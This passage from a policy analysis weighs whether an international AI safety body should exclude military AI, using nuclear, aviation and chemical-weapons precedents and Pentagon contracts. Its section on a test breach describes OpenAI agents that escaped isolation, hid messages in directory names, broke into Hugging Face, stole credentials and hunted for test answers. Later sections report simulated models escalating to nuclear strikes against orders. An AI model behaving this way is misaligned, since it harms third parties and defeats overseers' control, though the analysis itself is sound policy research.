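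The exemption itself is taking longer. Australia and the agency are still negotiating how much notice Australia must give, what inspectors can verify before the fuel becomes exempt, and when safeguards resume. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported in June 2026 that consultations were continuing. In November 2025, the AUKUS governments promised in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement published by the mission, that the agency would be able to confirm throughout a submarine's life that nobody had diverted declared material. If they can keep that promise without showing inspectors the reactor, they will have demonstrated a way to verify commitments without revealing military technology, which an AI body would badly need.

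South Korea began the same process in 2026. In February, Rauf (2026) complained that it was not evident Seoul had officially told the agency about its plans. By November the agency had reported that South Korea had met its reporting obligations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. The article also reports that no country has concluded a paragraph 14 arrangement, though Brazil is also in talks. South Korea plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%. That fuel is much less useful for weapons than Australia's, but Korean plants would handle it in bulk, and small losses of bulk material are harder to trace than a missing reactor.

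A South Korean foreign ministry official told the newspaper that Washington would not supply the uranium if the talks with the IAEA went badly. The agency cannot forbid the submarines, so its influence comes largely from the supplier's power to withhold fuel. A country that could enrich its own uranium, as Brazil can, has less reason to worry about being refused fuel.

China objects to how the agency is handling both cases. It held a workshop in Vienna in April 2025 with representatives of 33 member states, and it called for an intergovernmental discussion of the exemption in a circular published by the IAEA. In November 2026 its ambassador, Li Song, told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The AUKUS governments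 reply that each state has the right to negotiate safeguards with the agency in confidence. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), they accuse China of promoting "a political narrative".

The template allows this dispute because it requires each arrangement to be "in agreement with the Agency" without specifying whether the board has to approve it. Officials say that a finished arrangement will go to the board "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the board could refuse it. The drafters of an AI exemption would have to specify who approves it. China has argued for giving every member a say over a rival's exempt material, but it might be less willing to apply that principle to its own exempt work.

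Iran shows how a government could use the exemption as an excuse. Iran says it needs its enriched uranium, including the 60% stock, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have not seen Iran's enrichment sites since June 2025, and the IAEA does not know exactly where one plant at Isfahan is. Paragraph 14 did not cause this loss of access, since Iran shut the inspectors out after the attacks without invoking it. A state that did invoke it honestly would still have to report how much material it held.

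Relocation is therefore possible under the IAEA's rules, but it is expensive and leaves a record. The agency would know how much uranium a navy had but could lose sight of it for decades, so detection is only partial. The exclusion has done no visible harm in half a century, but until now no country without nuclear weapons has come close to using it, so it has not really been tested.

### Civil aviation

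The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for aircraft, pilots and air traffic control. Article 3 limits the convention to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", which include those used in military, customs and police services. An aircraft's status is usually taken to depend on its use, so an airliner that an air force charters to carry troops may become a state aircraft for that flight. This exclusion is as vague as some of the AI exclusions, but governments have kept it for eighty years.

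They could do so because an airline has nothing to gain from calling its aircraft military, since it would lose its passengers and some of its legal rights. Article 3 bars state aircraft from flying over another country without special permission, whereas Article 5 lets many unscheduled civil flights cross without prior permission. Governments have instead been tempted to present state flights as civil. After 2001 the CIA moved terrorism suspects on private jets that flew as civil aircraft. In 2006 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on law, concluded that aircraft carrying out such state functions could not claim civil status.

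The convention also places a small duty on governments, which must have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their military and other state aircraft. A Soviet fighter still shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing all 269 people on board. The following year ICAO's members adopted Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It took effect only in 1998, ten years after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

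Armed forces can thus cause disasters that ICAO's ordinary standards do nothing to prevent, though none as large as the catastrophes an AI body would exist to stop. These disasters have been easy to detect, because people notice when an airliner is lost, but accountability has been slow. In May 2025, ICAO's council found that Russia had breached the convention over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile had destroyed over Ukraine nearly eleven years earlier.

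### Chemical weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt militaries. Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article II defines these weapons largely by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, for example, but an army may not put it in artillery shells. The convention permits military work with toxic chemicals only if it does not use their toxicity as a method of warfare.

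The Chemical Weapons Convention lets armies make nerve agents to test masks and protective suits. It caps the most dangerous listed chemicals at one tonne per country for all permitted purposes, and inspectors visit the laboratories that make them for defence. Inspectors therefore do not have to rely only on a government's stated purpose, since a ministry with ten tonnes of sarin could not plausibly claim that it was for testing masks.

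The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into military sites under a procedure called managed access. The host country may put away documents, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only some rooms, chosen at random. It may also limit chemical analysis to testing for listed substances, so that samples reveal nothing else about the site. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is not a weapon.

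The strongest form of inspection is the challenge inspection in Article IX, which lets any party demand that inspectors visit any site in another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host must then let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No party appears ever to have asked for one. When Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent in 2018, it asked the OPCW to identify the poison instead. A government that demanded an inspection might have to reveal its intelligence, and would look foolish if the host had removed the evidence before the inspectors got in.

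The Chemical Weapons Convention has no military exclusion, but Congress in effect added one for the United States in its 1998 law implementing the treaty. The law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis.

By July 2023, countries had destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The OPCW supervised the destruction through routine inspection, and much of the work took place on military land. Syria, however, kept using sarin and chlorine after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The convention bans work based on its purpose, so moving the work to another user does not exempt it. But the convention is much better at confirming the destruction of declared stocks than at finding hidden ones.

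### The nuclear test ban

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty almost entirely avoids the need to distinguish military from civilian explosions, because Article I prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". During the negotiations, China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but gave it up. An exception would have let states present weapon tests as peaceful, because a device that digs a canal also yields data for a weapon.

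The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in Vienna, is building a network of 337 stations and laboratories to detect explosions in the ground, the oceans and the air, and to sample the air for radioactive traces. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests without any host having to open a military site. But very small explosions are hard to distinguish from other activity, and in 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a standard of zero nuclear yield.

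The nuclear test ban does not limit existing arsenals, so governments could still cause a catastrophe with weapons they tested long ago. It is also not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, so neither has accepted the on-site inspections that would begin once the ban took effect. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. A rule that covers everyone may influence even governments that refuse to be legally bound by it, if they expect others to notice a violation.

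### What carries over to AI

Nuclear safeguards depend on a scarce physical material that inspectors can weigh. Computing power may or may not be able to play the same part, but a finished AI model clearly cannot. Taking ten kilograms of uranium from a store leaves a shortfall in the accounts, whereas a ministry that copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who found every model where it should be could not tell whether an army also had a copy. An AI version of paragraph 14 could at most require a government to report the total computing power it used under the exemption.

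The test ban and Article 3 *bis* both rely on outsiders being able to detect violations. Training a dangerous model, or stealing one, would give no comparable signal. The victim of an attack using the model might notice it but not know which country was responsible. A rule against particular acts involving AI would therefore deter armies less than the ban on shooting down airliners, where investigators can examine the wreckage and radar records.

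Separate military supply chains also help to explain why ICAO could leave air forces out. Some military aircraft share an airframe with an airliner, but an airline could not hide a fighter programme in its fleet, and an air force does not need it to. The nuclear industry has no such separation, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments accepted the most intrusive civilian inspections in that industry. In this respect, frontier AI is much more like the nuclear industry than aviation, so ICAO's exclusion would be a poor model for an AI safety body.

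### Narrow mandates rarely reached the great powers' weapons

Supporters of a civilian-only AI body often hope to extend it to armed forces later. The older bodies did gain new powers, usually after a disaster. The shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983 led to Article 3 *bis*, which protects civilians but does not put air forces under supervision. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led the IAEA's members to approve the Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but it mainly affects countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons.

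The closest the IAEA came to military material in the nuclear-armed states was the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. The United States, Russia and the agency worked on a way to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing secrets. A shielded instrument would measure a sealed container and show inspectors only whether the contents met agreed criteria. The three parties solved most of the technical problem, which had looked like the hard part, and drafted a model agreement, but neither government put it into effect.

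The history is short and the cases are few, but in none of them did a great power later open its own weapons programme to a body that had initially excluded it. This is discouraging for anyone who would accept a military exclusion as a first step.

### When an exclusion did little harm

The aviation exclusion caused the least trouble, mainly because an operator who left the civil system lost more than it gained. The designers of an AI body could try to reproduce that by withdrawing the certificate a developer needs to sell abroad if it moves its work under a defence exemption. The EU's AI Act similarly keeps a company under its rules if it also sells its military system to civilians. The loss would have to be large enough to matter to a developer with a big defence contract, a consideration airlines never faced.

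Paragraph 14 is tolerable for a different reason. A navy that withdraws uranium from safeguards is still banned from making a bomb with it, and the agency still knows how much was withdrawn. An exemption for military AI would be much less dangerous if the exempt armed forces had accepted a ban on the catastrophic act itself and had to report what they withdrew from oversight. Without such a ban, other governments would learn from a declaration only that the rules had stopped applying.

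It also helped that exempt users needed something from the states that wanted the rules. South Korea has reason to cooperate with the IAEA because the United States could withhold fuel. An AI body could put similar pressure on countries that import their chips. It would have much less influence over the United States, whose companies design most of those chips and train many of the strongest models.

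## Can civilian and military frontier AI be told apart?

The American companies that train many of the strongest models also supply the Pentagon, mostly with versions of what they sell to the public. If the body excluded military AI, someone would have to decide which of these companies' work is civilian. A large training run is easy to detect, but nothing about it shows who will use the model. An army can also adapt a finished model on so few chips that outsiders would probably never notice.

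### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as part of a "commercial-first approach", according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). That December it opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform for unclassified work, and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The military edition of ChatGPT helps with planning, policy, logistics and administration, and more than three million people could use it, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Fortune (2026) reported that this edition keeps its data in its own environment and that the data is not used to train models. Otherwise, it is meant to feel like the commercial product.

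On 1 May 2026 the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) announced that eight companies would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the deals cover the most highly classified systems and include suppliers of open-source models. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying. In July Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Defence Secretary Hegseth that the Pentagon had not shown Congress the terms either, and asked whether all eight companies had signed the same ones. An international safety body would need those contracts to learn how far a classified model differs from the public one, and it would be requesting them as a foreign organisation.

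The US government sometimes gets a model before the public does. Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, before its public release. A body that tested models only when companies wanted to release them to the public would have tested Mythos after the agency had started using it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

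Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the terms on which the military could use a commercial model. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote in February that his company had been the first to put frontier models on classified government networks and had built custom models for national-security customers. The armed forces used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values. It also refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, because he thought current models were not reliable enough.

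Fortune (2026) reported that these limits were in the contract and in safeguards Anthropic had trained or built into its models. The Pentagon wanted them removed. Its spokesman said it had no interest in either use but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out these uses than about whether the Pentagon planned them.

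The government ended its contracts with Anthropic, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon keep its products out of defence contracts. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a California judge called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

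The appeals court's reasoning matters more to a safety body than the result. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and that the majority did not require hostile intent.

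The court thus accepted that training decisions still affect how a model behaves in classified use. Suppose a civilian safety body required developers to train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with attacks on power grids. A model that met the standard would also refuse those requests at the Pentagon unless someone removed the refusals, and officials could call it a supply-chain risk for the same reason. The ruling does not mention international standards, and it may not stand. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full court in October for a rehearing, which the government opposed in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

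OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept some control over how it delivers the model. It said that its agreement covers only cloud use, that it does not supply models with their "guardrails off", and that it runs its own classifiers, programs that can flag forbidden requests. It claims that this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, a supplier can monitor at least some military use from inside a classified system, which is more than most advocates of a safety body hope for. But no outsider has confirmed the claim, and Warren asked in her letter whether the May agreement kept the February terms.

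### Claude, then Grok, in the war with Iran

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, a day after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give way. Its main targeting aid was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications in one display. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven had included Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024. Commanders could use the two together to list targets by type, rank them and produce new lists after each strike. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

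Hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Central Command used it anyway for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the Pentagon had given itself six months to phase Claude out.

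By June, Maven also included Grok. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn statement that the military "relies on derivatives of" xAI's commercial models, Asia Times reported. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) quotes the statement as crediting Maven with strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, though some accounts credit Grok. Defense One (2026) makes a similar correction about Claude, describing it as one part of the larger system.

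Palantir's Maven system could run on one company's model and then another's, which suggests that most of what makes it military is outside the model, in the secret data the model receives and the strike orders it helps prepare. An inspector who tested only Grok would learn about its general abilities, including dangerous ones, but very little about its part in choosing targets.

In September Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). An exemption for defence contracts would have covered the Pentagon's use of Claude but presumably not the group's, which would have stayed under civilian rules.

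The Pentagon has since moved away from Claude, at least officially. In November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

### China and models anyone can download

The Chinese evidence is thinner and mostly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a model tuned to answer military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them once others had downloaded the model.

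ChatBIT's makers trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the records averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which a single modern chip could do in under six hours.

In October 2025 Reuters reported that PLA procurement notices had begun to mention DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and had done so about a dozen times that year. The notices show only what the PLA wanted to buy, and the systems may not have worked or even existed. Still, a PLA unit could use DeepSeek without a special contract with its developer. A rule that exempted military work would not cover the model's training, because the developer would have trained it as a civilian product before the army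 used it.

The Pentagon's new interest in open-source models creates the same problem in the United States. A transfer notice would tell the civilian body when a company gave a licensed model to a defence ministry, but a ministry can download an open-source model without the company giving it anything.

### A training run is hard to hide

Training is much easier to find. A developer that wanted to perform 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would need about 290,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. This assumes the chips achieve 40% of that speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Each chip would then perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations over the 100 days.

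Each chip would draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, for a total of roughly 400 megawatts. That is about the average electricity use of 330,000 American homes. The number of chips needed depends on the assumed efficiency. At full speed, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in four months, but at 40% of full speed the same job would take about 24,000.

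| Work | Operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| Further training with 1% as much computing | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Further training with 0.01% as much | 10²³ | 29 | 40 kW |

A 400-megawatt site needs substations, large cooling equipment and a power supplier, which show up in satellite images and commercial records. A government could spread a training run over several smaller sites, but it would then need fast links between them. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the same run will probably take less power in a few years.

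From outside, however, a ministry's training run looks the same as a company's, and the two might even take place in the same building. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2, the data centre that powers xAI's Grok, as the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. When the NAACP, a civil-rights group, sued xAI over the site's gas turbines, the Justice Department took xAI's side. It argued that only four proprietary models, including Grok, were advanced enough for the Pentagon's national-security work, according to Gizmodo. Stanley warned in a statement that military tools would suffer if Grok could not be "deployed, refined, and upgraded" because of limits on power or computing.

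An international body that tried to limit training at Colossus 2 would face the same argument. Washington could make it without claiming that the site was a military base, because it has already told a court that a commercial data centre is necessary to its armed forces. A civilian-only mandate would therefore need a rule for shared sites. One option is to treat a site as civilian unless only the state uses it. That would keep almost all of today's frontier training within the body's remit, but governments might well refuse.

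### An adapted model fits in one room

Armies rarely need to train a model from scratch. They can connect a finished model to classified data without changing it, much as Palantir did with Claude, or train it a little further. The smallest job in the table would need 29 chips and 40 kilowatts, which a military base could supply without outsiders noticing.

A civilian body could therefore approve a model for refusing to help break into computer networks, and never see the military copy from which a defence laboratory had removed the refusals. The approval would still be accurate for the version the body tested.

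A digital fingerprint would offer a partial check. The body could compute a short code from the parameters of each model it approved, and a ministry could compute one from the model it was running. Matching codes would show that the parameters were unaltered, but not how the army used the model. If the codes differed, the body would know only that something had changed. The codes would probably differ most of the time, because armed forces have good reasons to adapt their models. The check would also require the ministry to compute its code honestly and on every copy.

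### How much computing an exclusion would remove today

Published budgets give a rough upper limit on the military share of frontier computing. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sought $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems in 2026. Another news report, *Pentagon signs deals with seven AI companies for classified military systems* (2026), describes a request for about $54 billion for autonomous weapons. These figures equal about 5% and 7% of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

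Both figures greatly overstate the military share, because most of the money would go on drones, aircraft and research. The outlets that reported them also cite no budget documents. The contracts of July 2025 are a closer measure. Even if all four contractors reached their ceilings in a single year, the Pentagon would pay $800 million, or 0.1% of the $725 billion that the four technology companies plan to invest. The $800 million leaves out the undisclosed payments of May 2026 and anything in secret budgets. The $725 billion includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but if only half of it went on AI, the share would still be about 0.2%.

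Usage figures suggest a similarly small number of chips. The Pentagon says that 1.3 million of its staff wrote "tens of millions of prompts" in five months, according to Warren. If they wrote 50 million prompts, each using 10,000 tokens and 10¹² operations per token, which is generous for office work, about 100 chips running continuously at the same 40% efficiency could have answered them all. This leaves out classified work and the hundreds of thousands of AI agents that staff set up, which may have used far more. But even a hundred times as much computing would take 10,000 chips, compared with 290,000 for the one training run.

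China publishes no comparable figure for military AI, so nobody can repeat the sum for the PLA.

Well under 1% of American frontier computing therefore appears to be exclusively military, so excluding only that work would remove very little from a safety body's oversight today. A broader clause could remove nearly everything, even with no change in the computing itself. OpenAI, Google and xAI all have agreements for classified work, so if the clause exempted any training run that produced a model for the armed forces, most of the leading American developers could claim it.

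### Checking a data centre without reading its secrets

Researchers have looked for ways to verify what a data centre is doing without exposing the owner's models or data. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for large training runs. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model held in their memory, in a form that inspectors could check later. The developer would keep a record of how it trained each model, and inspectors would take a sample of chips and ask for a training record that accounted for the snapshots. They would also need to track chip sales, so that nobody could train on chips outside the system.

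Random sampling detects large runs much more reliably than small ones. Suppose a site has 290,000 chips and inspectors check 300 of them at random. If a hidden run used 2,900 of the chips, or 1%, the inspectors would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing it. If it used only 29 chips, they would miss it 97% of the time. To have an even chance of finding the smaller run, they would need to check almost 7,000 chips.

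*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, so that the system could still work if one failed. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these approaches, but that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. A government determined to cheat would make such an attempt, using its own engineers and its physical control of the chips.

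These methods are designed to show how large a training run is and whether it matches what the developer declared. They do not show whether the run is civilian, because nothing in a chip's memory records who will use the finished model. An inspector could try to infer the purpose from the training data, but a defence ministry would want to hide that data. Frontier developers also train on huge general collections of text and code, which would look much the same for a civilian or a military model. Inspectors could therefore use this research directly to enforce a rule based on the size of a run, but they would still have to rely on the government's word to enforce one based on purpose.

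### What would change the answer

A military exclusion would have the greatest effect if a government ran its own frontier project, because even the narrowest wording would remove an entire training run from the body's oversight. No government appears to have announced that it is training its own models at the scale of the leading companies. In November 2024, however, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

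Money would not be much of an obstacle. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100, the 290,000 chips in the example would cost about $9 billion, excluding buildings and power. That is roughly 1% of the $961.6 billion that American defence leaders sought for 2026, according to WinBuzzer. A single budget could therefore make today's tiny military share out of date, although the site would take time to build and rivals would probably see it.

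The answer would also change if armed forces began training large models on their own secret data instead of adapting commercial ones. Military and civilian models would then differ more and be easier to tell apart, but the military ones would be less like anything a civilian body had tested. Tighter control over open-weight models would help differently, because armies would have to go back to suppliers, who could report the transfers.

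The US government could change the answer sooner through its contracts. If it published their terms, or let suppliers tell an outside body about serious failures their classifiers detect, outsiders could see some military use without inspecting a base. If it instead required companies to hand over models that it could modify freely, a civilian body would be unable to monitor them after delivery.

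## Which catastrophic risks run through the military?

Armed forces probably account for well under 1% of American frontier computing, but computing is a poor measure of danger, since even a small classifier in a missile warning centre could be dangerous. A civilian-only mandate would cover whatever companies build, including models they never release, but not systems that armed forces build or run. Its value therefore depends on where catastrophes are likely to start. Proposals for a safety body aim mostly to prevent five kinds of catastrophe: engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks, loss of control over an advanced system, errors by AI in nuclear command, and fast escalation between automated forces.

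### Engineered pathogens

AI could help someone design, grow or spread a pathogen that causes a pandemic. A terrorist would most likely use a commercial or open-weight model, which a civilian body could have tested before its release. But a state weapons programme could adapt a model in secret, and that body would have no right to inspect it.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for every party, including its military, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Excluding military AI from an international safety body would make such a programme slightly easier to hide than it already is.

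Defence ministries also do legitimate biological research, for instance on vaccines, and may train models on data that companies lack. Specialised biological models usually need far less computing power to train than the largest language models, so a computing threshold could miss them even if it applied to militaries.

There is very little public evidence linking military AI to biological weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) offers only the conjecture that models which escalate to nuclear weapons in simulations might do the same with biological or chemical ones. That concerns models choosing to use weapons, whereas the usual worry is that models will help people make them.

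### A breach during a test

One well-documented incident involved both a cyberattack and loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hard hacking tasks, to measure how dangerous its models were. For the test, it made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and left off the safeguards it uses in public products. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but they reached it through a previously unknown flaw in the server from which they installed software packages, according to OpenAI (2026).

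OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents then left messages for one another on the package server, encoded in directory names, although OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate. About 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. They searched for the answers on other companies' systems, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords and other credentials. Most of the agents already had a correct answer, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They continued because they had wrongly inferred that the scoring software would also check how they had found the answer.

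A company's agents did the damage, so a civilian mandate would apply. But the model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A body that licensed only public releases would not have examined it.

A duty to report incidents might not have helped in time either, because a developer cannot report a danger it has not recognised. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious this was, and the company cleaned up the server and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

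An international body could have done more afterwards because it could have chosen what to investigate. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the previous eight weeks, when the agents first learned to communicate, and the following six days, when they attacked OpenAI's own network.

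The breach happened during the kind of test that a safety body would require. Requiring every developer to measure its models' hacking ability would lead to more of these tests, so one of the body's first standards should cover how to isolate them. Armed forces will want to run similar tests, and if the body excluded military AI, nobody outside the armed forces would know how securely they ran them.

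The harm at Hugging Face was far from catastrophic. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and OpenAI shut down and locked away the prototype. The incident is good evidence that agents can find and combine unknown flaws in real systems that nobody told them to attack. It is much weaker evidence that they could shut down a national power grid, or that a model could permanently escape its owner's control.

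Military cyber units have a reason to build agents that can do worse, and a civilian mandate would not cover those agents.

### Accident or attack?

Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead. Beijing would have known roughly as much as Hugging Face did on 16 July, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the whole intrusion, probably using a tool built for security research. But it did not know which model was responsible or who was running it, and it reported the matter to the police.

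OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and announced it the next day. It started looking only because of a security alert on 19 July about its own systems.

A government in Hugging Face's position would have to guess the motive from the agents' behaviour, which was ambiguous. The agents copied test data, which few spies would want, but they also stole credentials for databases and cloud services and relayed their commands through public websites, as a professional hacking team might.

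The evidence that settled the question came from OpenAI's records, which included the agents' messages and written reasoning. A foreign government would not have those records, so it would have to take the owner's word that nobody had ordered the attack. A government caught in a deliberate attack would say the same thing. Even an honest owner might need days to find out whether anyone had ordered it, while the experts who want a US–China hotline worry about incidents that leave minutes to decide.

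A safety body could supply some independent evidence. Developers could register dangerous tests in advance and send the body a daily digital fingerprint of their logs. If an agent escaped, the body could confirm that a test had been running and that nobody had since rewritten the records. This would make a cover story harder to invent, though it would not prove that the escape was an accident.

If military AI were excluded, the body would hold nothing of the kind for defence laboratories. Yet an escape from a defence laboratory is the one a rival would be most likely to mistake for an attack.

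### AI in nuclear command

This danger arises almost entirely inside the armed forces of the nine nuclear-armed states. One source is false AI reports, such as the one that nearly led to war in spring 2026. War on the Rocks warns of another: AI tools that draft options for a leader and favour the more aggressive ones.

Governments do not publish how AI performs in their command systems, so most public evidence comes from simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose among 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack).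 They did not tell the models that it was a simulation.

Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the neutral scenario, the average score of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rose from about 10 to 26. All five models escalated at the start and none significantly de-escalated later, but most of the increases from the first day to the last were not statistically significant.

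Models with safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, and nuclear actions made up at most 0.21% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without safety training, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear, or roughly 20 per run.

These models are obsolete, but the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 still matters because a defence laboratory could undo a model's safety training. Rivera and colleagues think this is easy to do.

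A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar problems, including nuclear strikes that defied a supervisor's orders, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the models led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

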